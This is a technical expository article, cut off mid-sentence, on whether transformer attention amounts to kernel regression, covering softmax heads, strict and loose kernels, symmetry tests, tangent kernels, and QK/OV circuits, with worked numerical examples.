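# Whether kernel structure in transformer attention emerges from training or must be built in

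## Attention, kernels and kernel regression

A transformer is a neural network that processes sequences, most often text, and nearly all current large language models are transformers. Its central operation, attention, gives each position a weighted average of vectors from other positions, with weights based on how well the positions match. Kernel regression, a statistical method from the 1960s, similarly predicts an unknown quantity by averaging known answers, giving more weight to the cases that most resemble the new one. Several research groups have used this similarity to explain how transformers learn from examples in their input, and others have built new architectures on it. How much the similarity explains about any particular trained model is harder to settle, partly because researchers use "kernel" to mean different things.

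### Inside an attention head

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. Software first splits the text into tokens, usually words or fragments of words. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives "cious", "ing" and "pre" as typical fragments. The model stores an embedding, which is a learned vector of numbers, for each token in its vocabulary. Attention by itself ignores word order, so the model usually adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. From then on, the network works only with vectors.

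An attention head is the unit that does the averaging. Take the vector $e$ at the current position and the vectors $e_1, \dots, e_T$ at the positions in its context. The head multiplies them by three learned matrices, or projections:

$$q = W_q e, \qquad k_t = W_k e_t, \qquad v_t = W_v e_t.$$

The vector $q$ is the query, $k_t$ is the key of position $t$, and $v_t$ is its value. (Phuong and Hutter also add a learned constant to each, which changes nothing essential here.) The head then computes

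$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_t / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_u \exp(q \cdot k_u / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_t \alpha_t v_t,$$

where $d$ is the number of components in the query and in each key. The dot product $q \cdot k_t$ multiplies the two vectors component by component and adds up the results. It is large when the vectors point the same way, and larger still when they are long. The step that turns the scores into weights is the softmax: it exponentiates every score, which makes it positive, and divides by the total, which makes the weights sum to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Every softmax head therefore outputs an average of its values, trained or not.

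Vaswani and colleagues divided the scores by $\sqrt{d}$ because they suspected that widely spread scores push the softmax into a region where its gradients are tiny and learning slows. If the components of $q$ and $k$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$, so the scores spread out as $d$ grows. Their model ran eight heads in parallel in each layer, each with $d = 64$. In the part that generates text, they also masked later positions by setting the corresponding scores to minus infinity, so that a prediction could depend only on what came before it.

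The query and key projections combine into a single matrix, $W_q^\top W_k$, known as the QK matrix, because $q \cdot k_t = e^\top (W_q^\top W_k)\, e_t$. This matrix contains everything the head has learned about which positions match. The value projection determines what the head passes on once the attention weights are fixed.

### The loose and the strict sense of "kernel"

In the loose sense, a kernel is any function that scores the similarity of two inputs. To serve as a weight in an average, the score must also be non-negative. *Transformer Dissection* (Tsai, Bai and colleagues, 2019) uses the word this way when it rewrites attention as a kernel smoother, a statistical estimator that averages nearby data. Its definition needs only a non-negative kernel, a rule for which positions are visible, and a function that produces the values. In the original transformer, the kernel is $\exp(q \cdot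 k / \sqrt{d})$.

The strict sense comes from kernel methods in machine learning, and it asks for more. In the definition that Mialon (2022), in *On Inductive Biases for Machine Learning in Data Constrained Settings*, uses, a kernel $K$ must be symmetric, so that $K(x, x') = K(x', x)$, and for any finite list of points $z_1, \dots, z_m$ with real coefficients $c_1, \dots, c_m$ it must satisfy

$$\sum_{r,s=1}^{m} c_r\, c_s\, K(z_r, z_s) \ge 0.$$

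Mialon calls such a kernel positive definite. Many authors prefer "positive semi-definite" because the sum may equal zero, and "Mercer kernel" is also common. The condition guarantees a feature space, possibly of infinite dimension, in which each input $x$ has an image $\Phi(x)$ and the similarity of two inputs is the inner product $\langle \Phi(x), \Phi(x') \rangle$. A strict kernel therefore has a geometry, and a body of theorems describes what one can learn with it.

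A kernel can work well for smoothing without being positive definite. Statisticians have long used the Epanechnikov kernel, which is proportional to $1 - u^2$ when two inputs lie a distance $u$ of at most 1 apart, and zero beyond that. Take the points 0, 0.5 and 1. Neighbouring points score 0.75, the two outer points score 0 with each other, and each point scores 1 with itself. With coefficients $c = (2, -3, 2)$, the sum $\sum_{i,j} c_i c_j k(x_i, x_j)$ is $17 - 18 = -1$, where 17 comes from the diagonal terms and −18 from the rest. A positive-definite kernel never gives a negative sum, so the Epanechnikov kernel is not an inner product in any feature space, though it still works as a weighting function. For this reason, *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) includes a footnote explaining that it uses "kernel" in the sense of kernel regression,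 which should not be confused with the positive-definite sense.

Standard attention does not meet the strict definition of a kernel because it need not be symmetric. Its queries and keys come from different matrices, so the score between two tokens can change when their roles are reversed. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the transformer's kernel as asymmetric. Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026) reach the same conclusion from a statistical perspective in *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference*. They interpret attention as kernel smoothing but note that separate query and key maps rule out a Mercer kernel in the classical sense. Papers that disagree about whether attention is a kernel method may therefore be using different definitions of a kernel.

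### Kernel regression by hand

Suppose someone has a set of inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with known labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$ and wants to predict the label of a new input $x$. Nadaraya (1964), in *On Estimating Regression*, a note of three pages, and Watson in the same year proposed what statisticians now call the Nadaraya-Watson estimator:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \frac{\sum_i K_h(x - x_i)\, y_i}{\sum_j K_h(x - x_j)}.$$

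The estimator does not assume that the relation between inputs and labels has a particular shape, such as a straight line. It needs only the data, a kernel and a bandwidth $h$, which sets how quickly the weight falls as inputs move apart. The usual kernel is the Gaussian, $K_h(x - x_i) = \exp(-(x - x_i)^2 / 2h^2)$.

Suppose the known inputs are 0, 1 and 3, with labels 0, 1 and 0, and the new input is 1. With a bandwidth of 1, the kernel returns 0.61 for the input at 0, 1 for the input at 1, and 0.14 for the input at 3. Dividing each value by their sum, 1.74, gives the weights in the table.

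| Known input | Label | Squared distance from 1 | Weight, bandwidth 1 | Weight, bandwidth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 0.08 | under 0.001 |

Only the middle input has a nonzero label, so the prediction equals its weight, which is 0.57 with bandwidth 1 and 0.88 with bandwidth 0.5. Both predictions fall short of 1, the input's label in the data, because the estimator also gives weight to the neighbours. A very small bandwidth would return almost exactly 1, and a very large one would weight all three inputs equally and return their mean, one third. The best bandwidth depends on the task. A wide kernel averages away noise in the labels, but it blurs exact labels that change quickly from one input to the next.

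*Survival Analysis as Imprecise Classification with Trainable Kernels* (2025) maps kernel regression onto attention by treating the new input as the query, the known inputs as the keys and the labels as the values. The two formulas then match term by term. The classical estimator bases similarity on the distance between the raw inputs, but *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) stresses that attention learns its similarity from the labels in the training data. Two inputs that are far apart can therefore get a high score if treating them alike helped during training.

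### When dot products and distances agree

The other visible difference is that attention scores a pair by a dot product, while the Gaussian kernel scores it by distance. If the raw numbers in the small example above serve as queries and keys, the dot products of the query 1 with the keys 0, 1 and 3 are 0, 1 and 3, and the softmax turns them into weights of 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84. The input furthest from the query now gets most of the weight because 3 is the largest number, and the prediction drops to 0.11.

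The disagreement disappears when all the vectors have the same length. If $q$ and $k$ both have length one, then

$$\lVert q - k \rVert^2 = \lVert q \rVert^2 + \lVert k \rVert^2 - 2\, q \cdot k = 2 - 2\, q \cdot k,$$

so the squared distance falls exactly as the dot product rises. Putting this into the Gaussian kernel gives

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert q - k \rVert^2}{2h^2}\right) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{h^2}\right) \exp\!\left(\frac{q \cdot k}{h^2}\right).$$

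The factor $\exp(-1/h^2)$ is the same for every key, so it cancels from the numerator and denominator, leaving the softmax of the dot products, each divided by $h^2$. The appendix of *Online Vector Quantized Attention* (2026) gives the same derivation line by line. If one key is identical to the query and another is at right angles to it, the dot products are 1 and 0 and the squared distances are 0 and 2. With $h = 1$, both formulas give weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

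Strictly, only the keys need a common length. The query's length multiplies every term by the same factor, so it cancels. A key's length affects only its own term, so a long key gets more weight in dot-product attention than its distance from the query would give it, as happened with the input 3.

Santos and colleagues note that, on unit vectors, dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ amounts to setting the bandwidth to $h = d^{1/4}$, or $h^2 = \sqrt{d}$. With the original $d = 64$, $h$ is about 2.8, which is very wide because unit vectors can be at most 2 apart. A key pointing directly away from the query would still get 78 per cent of the weight of a key identical to the query. Real queries and keys can be much longer than unit vectors. If their components have variance 1, as Vaswani and colleagues assumed when justifying the scaling, vectors with 64 components have a typical length of 8, and the same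 formula then acts on their directions like a Gaussian of width about 0.35. A head has no separate bandwidth setting, but training can sharpen or flatten its weights by changing the lengths of the vectors.

### Learning from the prompt

Interest in comparing attention with kernel regression owes much to in-context learning, in which a large language model performs a task from examples in its prompt with no change to its weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) studied this in GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. The prompt typically contained between 10 and 100 solved examples, followed by a new case for the model to complete. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3 per cent correctly with only an instruction, 68.0 per cent with one example and 71.2 per cent with several. Brown, Mann and colleagues meant the term to be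 neutral on whether a model learns a new task from the examples or merely recognises one it met in training, although the word "learning" suggests the former.

Like a kernel regression problem, a prompt of this kind contains labeled inputs and one unlabeled input. The example from the table could be written as "0 gives 0, 1 gives 1, 3 gives 0", followed by the question "What does 1 give?" A language model outputs probabilities for the next token, so a model that ran the Nadaraya-Watson estimator with bandwidth 1 would put a probability of 0.57 on the answer "1". A model that found the same input earlier in the prompt and copied its label would put nearly all its probability on "1". Experimenters can tell the candidate rules apart by using prompts for which the rules' predictions differ.

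But a model with attention heads does not necessarily solve such prompts by kernel regression. The values in a head are learned vectors and need not encode labels. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 has over nine thousand heads across 96 layers, with further processing between layers. The whole network can therefore follow a quite different rule even if a single head averages its values.

Designers can also impose a kernel. *A Coulomb Particle Model for Learning Kernel Attention in Transformers* (2026) treats the softmax as one of many positive kernels, and a designer can choose another to control, for instance, how local or smooth the averaging is. Santos and colleagues replace the softmax with the Epanechnikov kernel, so their attention heads give distant keys a weight of exactly zero.

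The question is whether a given resemblance between attention and kernel regression comes from the attention formula, from training or from deliberate design. If it comes from the formula, an untrained head has it too, so it is not evidence of what a model has learned. If training produced it, it is evidence about that model and its data. If designers built it in, it shows what such an architecture can do, but not what an ordinary transformer does.

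## What the attention formula guarantees before any training

Tsai and colleagues give the weakest useful statement of the similarity between attention and kernel regression. An attention head with random weights already satisfies it, but a head can fail to satisfy stronger claims about kernels.

### Attention as a smoother

Their definition combines the non-negative kernel $k$, the value function $v$ and the visibility rule, or mask, $M$ with a feature space $\mathcal{X}$, which contains the vectors that enter the head. For a query vector $x_q$ that may see the keys in $M(x_q)$, the output is

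$$\sum_{x_k \in M(x_q)} \frac{k(x_q, x_k)}{\sum_{x_k' \in M(x_q)} k(x_q, x_k')}\; v(x_k).$$

The fractions form a probability distribution over the visible keys, and the output is the expected value of $v$ under it. Transformers differ in their choice of kernel and visible set. The original model adds a content vector and a position vector and applies one kernel to the sum. Transformer-XL, a later design for long texts, multiplies a content kernel by a position kernel and adds stored memories to the visible set. Sparse Transformer shrinks the visible set.

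According to a footnote, the kernel need not be symmetric or positive semi-definite. The definition also separates the mask from the kernel, so a head in a language model can have a symmetric kernel even though its mask blocks attention to later tokens.

The definition fits a softmax head whatever its projections contain. Suppose a random-number generator fills a small head with $d = 2$ as follows:

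$$W_q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & -1.2 \\ 0.8 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_k = \begin{pmatrix} -0.7 & 0.4 \\ 1.1 & -0.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With three visible tokens A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (1, 1), the head produces these weights:

| Query | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.388 | 0.235 | 0.377 |
| B | 0.523 | 0.130 | 0.347 |
| C | 0.557 | 0.084 | 0.359 |

In each row of the attention matrix, the weights on the visible positions are positive and sum to one. So for any value projection, each component of the output lies between the smallest and largest values of that component among the value vectors at those positions. This holds before training, and training cannot change it.

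Under the formula, the ratio of the weights on two keys depends only on the query and those two keys. If C is removed from the context, A's weights on A and B become 0.623 and 0.377, in the same ratio as before. The formula also limits the rank of the QK matrix to $d$. The original transformer's vectors have 512 components and its heads have $d = 64$, so each head compares positions along at most 64 directions.

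### Four claims of increasing strength

Calling attention kernel regression can mean any of four things. Three are claims about a single head: it has the smoother form, its kernel is symmetric, and its weights are based on distance. The fourth is that the model's answer is an average of labels. For softmax heads, each claim implies the ones before it, if the label average uses distance-based weights.

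| Claim | What it asserts | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Smoother form | The output averages values with positive weights that sum to one | A negative weight, or weights with a different sum |
| Symmetric kernel | The weights come from a symmetric, positive semi-definite kernel on one embedding space | Weights that no such kernel can produce |
| Distance-based weighting | The weight falls with distance, with a bandwidth suited to the task | A near key with less weight than a far one, or a bandwidth that gives poor predictions |
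| Label averaging | The model's answer is the kernel-weighted average of the labels in its context | An answer outside the range of those labels, or one that responds to a label by more or less than its weight |

The symmetric kernel needs some care, because different kernels can give the same weights. Multiplying all of one query's kernel values by a constant changes nothing after the softmax divides by the total. The claim is therefore false only if no choice of constants yields a symmetric, positive semi-definite kernel. A test on three tokens gets round this. Write $\alpha_{AB}$ for the weight that query A gives to key B. If a symmetric kernel produced the weights, then

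$$\alpha_{AB}\,\alpha_{BC}\,\alpha_{CA} = \alpha_{AC}\,\alpha_{CB}\,\alpha_{BA},$$

because each token acts as the query once on each side and the constants cancel. In the random head the left side is 0.045 and the right side is 0.017. The random head therefore has the smoother form and lacks a symmetric kernel. A useful head can fail for the same reason. If each letter gives a score of 2 to the next letter in the cycle A, B, C, A and 0 to the others, it places 0.79 of its weight on its successor, and the two products are 0.49 and 0.001.

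Symmetry alone does not make a kernel positive semi-definite. Suppose two tokens each score the other at 2 and themselves at 0. These scores are symmetric, and each token gives 0.88 of its weight to the other and 0.12 to itself. A positive semi-definite kernel would require $\alpha_{AA}\,\alpha_{BB} \ge \alpha_{AB}\,\alpha_{BA}$, but here the products are 0.01 and 0.78. So a head that looks for tokens unlike the current one does not have a positive semi-definite kernel, even when its QK matrix is symmetric. If embeddings can point in any direction, the kernel is positive semi-definite exactly when the QK matrix is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. The Reformer, a variant that Shreshtth and colleagues mention, guarantees this by using one matrix for both projections. Two different projections can also multiply to such a matrix, so the test applies to their product.

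A head with a symmetric kernel need not weight keys by distance. If the QK matrix is zero, every score is zero and the head gives all keys equal weight. The kernel $\exp(x x')$ on raw numbers is also symmetric and positive semi-definite, yet for the query 1 it gave 0.84 of the weight to the input 3 and only 0.11 to the identical input 1.

Whoever tests distance-based weighting must choose the space in advance. Every strict kernel defines a distance in its own feature space,

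$$\lVert \Phi(x) - \Phi(x') \rVert^2 = K(x, x) + K(x', x') - 2K(x, x').$$

When $K(x, x)$ is the same for all inputs, the weight automatically falls as distance in the kernel's feature space grows. A tester who picked the space after seeing the weights could therefore find distance-based weighting almost regardless of what the weights were. Requiring the weights to fall with distance in the original embedding space does constrain them.

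A head can also weight inputs by distance without using their labels. Suppose the inputs 0, 1 and 3 have labels 0, 1 and 0, and each number $x$ is represented by the vector $(x, x^2, 1)$. If the query is $(x, 1)$ and the keys are $(x_i, -x_i^2/2)$, leaving out the factor $\sqrt{d}$, which the projections can absorb, each score is $x x_i - x_i^2/2$. This differs from $-(x - x_i)^2/2$ only by a term that is the same for every key, so the head gives exactly the Gaussian weights of the earlier example: 0.35, 0.57 and 0.08 for a new input of 1. If its values carry the inputs instead of the labels, it outputs their weighted average, 0.81. The weighted average of the labels is 0.57, but changing the labels does not change the head's output. This head's QK matrix is asymmetric, yet its weights come from a symmetric kernel, which is possible because its embeddings lie on a curve and do not fill the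 space.

### A kernel with two feature spaces

*Transformers are Deep Infinite-Dimensional Non-Mercer Binary Kernel Machines* (Wright and Gonzalez, 2021) sets out to develop a theory specific to the asymmetric kernel of a softmax head. The kernel is the same exponential, $\exp(q \cdot k / \sqrt{d})$, treated as a function of the vector $t$ from which the query is computed and the vector $s$ from which the key is computed. "Binary" refers to these two inputs, which may come from different sets. In translation, for instance, the queries can come from the text the model is writing and the keys from the source sentence.

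A Mercer kernel comes with a Hilbert space of functions, meaning a space with an inner product, in which the value of a function $f$ at $x$ equals the inner product of $f$ with $K(x, \cdot)$. Wright and Gonzalez replace it with a pair of Banach spaces, which have a notion of length but need no inner product. One contains functions of $t$ and the other functions of $s$, and a pairing between the two spaces does the work of the inner product. Each side has its own feature map. When $d = 1$, the construction is just the series for the exponential:

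$$\exp(qk) = \sum_{n=0}^{\infty} \frac{q^n}{\sqrt{n!}} \cdot \frac{k^n}{\sqrt{n!}}.$$

A token has one infinite list of features as a query and another as a key. Training changes the kernel by changing $W_q$ and $W_k$, whereas classical kernel methods usually fix the kernel before training.

From this starting point they argue that dot-product attention can learn any asymmetric, indefinite kernel, where "indefinite" means not positive semi-definite. Their theorem concerns a continuous function $F(t, s)$ on closed and bounded sets. For any tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, there are a dimension $d$ and functions $q_1, \dots, q_d$ and $k_1, \dots, k_d$, each a two-layer neural network, such that

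$$\Bigl|\, F(t, s) - \sum_{\ell=1}^{d} q_\ell(t)\, k_\ell(s) \,\Bigr| < \varepsilon$$

for every $t$ and $s$. Setting $F$ to the logarithm of the desired kernel, up to scaling, lets the exponentiated dot product approximate that kernel. The logarithm requires the kernel's values to be positive.

"Learn" is a strong word for this result, because the theorem proves that suitable networks exist but not that training would find them. The dimension $d$ may also have to grow as the tolerance shrinks. Wright and Gonzalez acknowledge that the theorem applies to a variant of the transformer, in which a two-layer network replaces each projection matrix. An ordinary head is more limited. If each embedding is a single number, the head's score is linear in the key, so the largest or smallest key always gets the most weight unless all the weights are equal. Such a head cannot favor the key nearest the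 query when that key is in the middle of the range. Adding the square of the number to the embedding, as above, removes this limit, and in a full transformer earlier layers could supply such a feature.

Wright and Gonzalez also trained transformers with different kernels while keeping separate query and key projections. On a small German-to-English translation task, averaged over five runs, the standard kernel reached 30.4 BLEU (a score for overlap with reference translations), the Gaussian kernel 30.3, a quadratic kernel 29.6, and a kernel equal to the distance between query and key 19.5. But on two-class sentiment classification, the distance kernel reached 76.8 per cent accuracy and the standard kernel 76.7. Their distance kernel gives more weight to keys further from the query, the reverse of the usual distance-based weighting. A network with separate projections can compensate by placing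 its queries far from the keys it needs.

They suggest that the infinite feature lists of the standard and Gaussian kernels partly explain the translation results. The support is thin. On a larger English-to-French task, the standard kernel scored 35.1, while the quadratic kernel, whose feature list is finite, and another kernel with infinitely many features both scored 34.5.

### The triviality objection

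If every softmax head is a smoother, and if attention can approximate any positive kernel, then calling a head a kernel smoother doesn't seem to rule anything out. Any table of positive weights could be defined as a kernel, so the label would fit a head that copies names, a head that tracks punctuation and a head with random weights equally well.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, cautions that a classical kernel is a fixed function of its inputs, whereas an attention kernel compares hidden states that may already mix information from everything earlier in the sequence. The ratio of two attention weights therefore does not depend on other positions only when the vectors entering the head are held fixed. In the second layer, changing a third token can change those vectors and therefore the ratio.

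The objection is right that the formula guarantees the smoother form, but it does not apply to the stronger claims. The random head failed the symmetry test because, for embeddings with more than one component, the QK matrix is symmetric with probability zero when the entries of $W_q$ and $W_k$ are drawn independently from a continuous distribution. A trained head with a nearly symmetric QK matrix would therefore have a property that the formula does not guarantee, as would a head that weights by distance or a model that averages labels. Experiments can also refute claims that trained models have these properties.

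Writing attention as a kernel smoother is still useful for designing variants. It let Tsai and colleagues change one part of attention while holding the rest fixed, for example by training translation models with symmetric kernels. But it explains no more about what one head does than the attention formula itself.

### From one head to a whole model

Even this guarantee stops at the output of a single head. Tsai and colleagues apply their definition only to attention and treat the transformer's other operations separately. In the simplified form that Zhao uses, a layer turns its vectors $H$ into

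$$U = H + \text{MHA}(H), \qquad H' = U + \text{MLP}(U),$$

where MHA is the combined output of several heads and MLP is a feed-forward network that processes each position separately. The two additions are residual connections, which carry earlier vectors forward.

A combination of smoothers need not be a smoother. Suppose one head gives two labelled examples weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The learned matrix that combines the heads can double the first head's output and subtract the second's, so the combined weights are 1.1 and −0.1. If the labels are 0 and 1, the result is −0.1, which cannot be an average of the labels because it lies outside their range.

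Residual connections also make subtraction easy. Suppose two positions hold the numbers 0 and 1, and a head averages them with equal weights and a value projection that multiplies by −1. Adding the head's output to the original numbers gives −0.5 and 0.5, which are their deviations from the mean. A smoother with positive weights cannot produce these deviations from the same inputs. Feed-forward layers then apply nonlinear functions, which could, for instance, round a label average of 0.57 to 1.

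Even if a head averages value vectors that encode labels, the model's output probability can differ from the average of the probabilities each label would produce alone, because the model applies a softmax after the averaging. Suppose a "yes" label gives scores of 4 and 0 to the words "yes" and "no", and a "no" label gives them 0 and 4. With weights of 0.75 on the "yes" label and 0.25 on the "no" label, the averaged scores are 3 and 1, which the softmax turns into a probability of 0.88 for "yes". Averaging the probabilities that each label would produce alone gives 0.74.

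Conversely, several heads and layers could jointly compute a weighted average of the labels even if no head had a symmetric kernel. Examining one head's weights therefore does not settle whether a model averages labels. Even if a model's answers look like label averages, that does not identify a head that does the averaging.

### Removing the softmax

Theorists often study attention without the softmax because it is easier to analyse. The head then multiplies each value by the raw dot product, and the smoother form disappears. Zhao's example is linear regression, where the task is to find a vector $w$ such that $x_i \cdot w$ is close to $y_i$ for $n$ examples. Take the squared error $\frac{1}{2n}\sum_i (x_i \cdot w - y_i)^2$, start at $w = 0$ and take one gradient step of size $\eta$. The prediction for a new input $x_*$ is then

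$$x_* \cdot w_1 = \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_i y_i\, (x_* \cdot x_i).$$

A head without a softmax can compute this sum if the query is the new input, the keys are the known inputs and the values are the labels. For the known inputs 0, 1 and 3 with labels 0, 1 and 0, the prediction at $-1$ is $-\eta/3$, which is below every label.

Without the softmax, the kernel is the plain dot product, which is symmetric and positive semi-definite, but the coefficients can be negative and need not sum to one. A head can therefore have a strict kernel without having the smoother form, so the four claims form a hierarchy only for softmax heads. A head without the softmax does have an exact link to gradient descent, which a softmax head does not automatically have.

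Keeping the division but dropping the exponential is worse. Raw scores of 1 and −0.9 add up to 0.1, so dividing by the total gives weights of 10 and −9. When Tsai and colleagues used the linear kernel in their models, training did not converge for either translation or text prediction. They argue that the cause was negative scores, which violate the smoother's assumption of positive weights.

Negative weights are not a fault in every kernel method. Shreshtth and colleagues contrast attention with Gaussian process regression, a Bayesian method whose average prediction has the same form as kernel ridge regression:

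$$m(x_*) = k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y.$$

Here $K$ holds the kernel values between known inputs, $k_*$ those between the new input and the known ones, $y$ the labels and $\sigma^2$ the noise variance. The inverse corrects for known inputs that resemble each other. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, no noise and a new input of 2, the known inputs 0, 1 and 3 get weights of −0.31, 0.73 and 0.51. The Nadaraya-Watson estimator gives them 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. Shreshtth and colleagues describe the softmax as only an approximation to the inversion, with computation that grows with the square of the number of examples instead of the cube. A single softmax head cannot assign a negative weight such as −0.31, although a network with several heads or residual connections can.

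### Kernels over the training data

Researchers also call neural networks kernel machines in a sense that has nothing to do with attention. Here the kernel compares training examples, and it describes how gradient descent changes the whole network. Let $f(x; w)$ be the network's output for input $x$, with $w$ now standing for all its weights. The tangent kernel at time $t$ in training is

$$K_t(x, x') = \nabla_w f(x; w_t) \cdot \nabla_w f(x'; w_t).$$

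The tangent kernel is large when a small change of weights that raises the output for $x'$ also raises it for $x$. For the one-weight model $f(x; w) = wx$, the gradient is $x$ and the kernel is $x x'$. The tangent kernel is an inner product of gradients, so it is always symmetric and positive semi-definite, unlike the kernel of an attention head.

If training takes very small steps on the summed squared error, with the usual factor of one half, the output for any input $x$ changes at the rate

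$$\frac{d f_t(x)}{dt} = -\sum_i K_t(x, x_i)\,\bigl(f_t(x_i) - y_i\bigr),$$

where the sum runs over the training examples. Zhao explains when this becomes an ordinary kernel method. In a very wide network with suitable scaling, each weight moves so little that $K_t$ stays close to its initial value, and training behaves like kernel regression with a fixed kernel. It does not take the Nadaraya-Watson form: the trained network fits the training labels exactly, and its coefficients can be negative. Zhao stresses that a fixed tangent kernel cannot explain how a practical network forms new internal representations, since the theory assumes that the features barely change.

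The path kernel extends the idea to networks whose features do change, by accumulating the tangent kernel over training. Adding up the changes above from the start of training to time $T$ gives

$$f_T(x) = f_0(x) - \sum_i \int_0^T K_t(x, x_i)\,\bigl(f_t(x_i) - y_i\bigr)\, dt.$$

The path kernel is $\int_0^T K_t(x, x_i)\, dt$. Writing the output as a sum of path kernels times coefficients requires pulling the errors $f_t(x_i) - y_i$ out of the integral as an average for each training example. That average depends on $x$, whereas the coefficients of an ordinary kernel machine are the same for every new input. The formula is exact for small-step training of any smooth network, so it is open to the same triviality objection as the smoother form.

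Neither kernel describes in-context learning directly, because the sums above run over the training set and a prompt with ten solved examples is a single input $x$. Label averaging instead uses those ten examples as its data.

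## Symmetry, direction and position in trained attention heads

Training could align a head's query and key projections and so give it the symmetric kernel that a random head lacks. Anyone can check this on models with published weights, because the QK matrix is the product of two weight matrices. Models trained to fill in hidden words acquire partly symmetric QK matrices, while models trained to predict the next word mostly do not. But a head with a low symmetry score may still match tokens by similarity, as induction heads do when they find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.

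### The QK and OV circuits

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, reverse-engineered very small transformers with at most two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. They pair each head's QK matrix, which sets the attention weights, with an OV matrix, $W_o W_v$, which determines what the head adds to a position's vector when it attends to another position. Here $W_o$ is the output matrix, which maps the averaged values back to the size of the embeddings. If $x_t$ is the vector at position $t$, the head adds

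$$\sum_s \alpha_{ts}\, W_o W_v\, x_s,$$

where $\alpha_{ts}$ is the weight that position $t$ gives to position $s$.

If we run an attention-only model once, record every attention weight, and then run it again with those weights held fixed, the output scores in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens. This is because all of the model's nonlinearity is in the softmax.

In a one-layer model, multiplying by the embedding matrices turns the QK and OV parts of a head into tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The QK table gives the attention score between each token and each earlier token. The OV table gives the change in the score of each possible next token when the head attends to each earlier token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has roughly 2.5 billion entries. The tables also explain why a head that makes "mind" more likely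 after "keep ... in" and "bay" more likely after "keep ... at" must also make the errors "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind" more likely. The word "in" or "at" affects only how much the head attends to "keep", while "keep" alone determines which next words the head makes more likely.

Claims about symmetric kernels and distance concern only the QK matrix. Whether the head averages anything like a label depends on the OV matrix. Many heads copy the tokens they attend to. In a one-layer model with 12 heads, Elhage and colleagues judged that 10 were mainly copying, based on the eigenvalues of each head's OV table. An eigenvector of a matrix $M$ is a vector that $M$ only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. A positive eigenvalue in the OV table marks a combination of tokens that raises its own scores when the head attends to it. A random matrix should have about as many positive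 eigenvalues as negative ones. They treat mostly positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying, but warn that a head with such a matrix can still lower the scores of some tokens it attends to.

### A head that attends one way

Any square matrix $M$ is the sum of a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part,

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}(M + M^\top), \qquad N = \tfrac{1}{2}(M - M^\top).$$

Take two tokens with embeddings A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), and a head with the QK matrix

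$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 4 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ -2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Leaving out the factor $\sqrt{d}$, the first row contains the scores that A gives to A and B as keys, and the second row contains those that B gives. The softmax turns them into these weights:

| Matrix used for the scores | A's weight on B | B's weight on A |
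|---|---|---|
| $M$ | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| Symmetric part only | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Antisymmetric part only | 0.88 | 0.12 |

With the full matrix, A attends almost entirely to B, and B attends mostly to itself. The symmetric part alone would make B divide its attention equally. The antisymmetric part adds 2 to A's score for B and subtracts 2 from B's score for A.

An asymmetric matrix does not always rule out a symmetric kernel, however. Under the antisymmetric part alone, both tokens give B a weight of 0.88. Adding 4 to both scores in B's query row leaves its weights unchanged and gives the symmetric matrix with rows (0, 2) and (2, 4), whose exponentials form a positive semi-definite kernel. A symmetric kernel can therefore reproduce the antisymmetric part when it encodes a preference that all queries share. The antisymmetric part can also encode a cycle that no symmetric kernel can reproduce, in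 which A attends to B, B to C and C to A. Measuring $M$ alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

### Symmetry measured in published models

Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, measured how symmetric QK matrices are in dozens of published models. Their score compares the sizes of the two parts:

$$s = \frac{\lVert S \rVert^2 - \lVert N \rVert^2}{\lVert M \rVert^2},$$

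where $\lVert \cdot \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. A symmetric matrix scores 1, an antisymmetric one −1, and the matrix in the example above scores (12 − 8)/20 = 0.2. A large matrix of independent random numbers scores close to 0, because its two parts are about equally large. The formula that Saponati and colleagues print has an extra factor of 2, which contradicts their stated range of −1 to 1, so their published values may be on a doubled scale. That would not change which models score higher.

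A second score measures directionality. It adds up the lengths of the unusually long rows of the QK matrix, does the same for the unusually long columns, and divides the difference between the two totals by their sum. A score of −1 means that only columns are unusually long. Each column multiplies one component of the key's vector, so a long column gives that component a large effect on whether a position receives attention.

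They expected both scores to depend on the training objective. When token $j$ helps to predict token $i$, a training step adds a multiple $\beta_{ij}$ of the matrix $x_i x_j^\top$ to the QK matrix. BERT, which Google released in 2018, learned by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides. In such bidirectional training, a pair of hidden tokens contributes

$$\beta_{ij}\, x_i x_j^\top + \beta_{ji}\, x_j x_i^\top,$$

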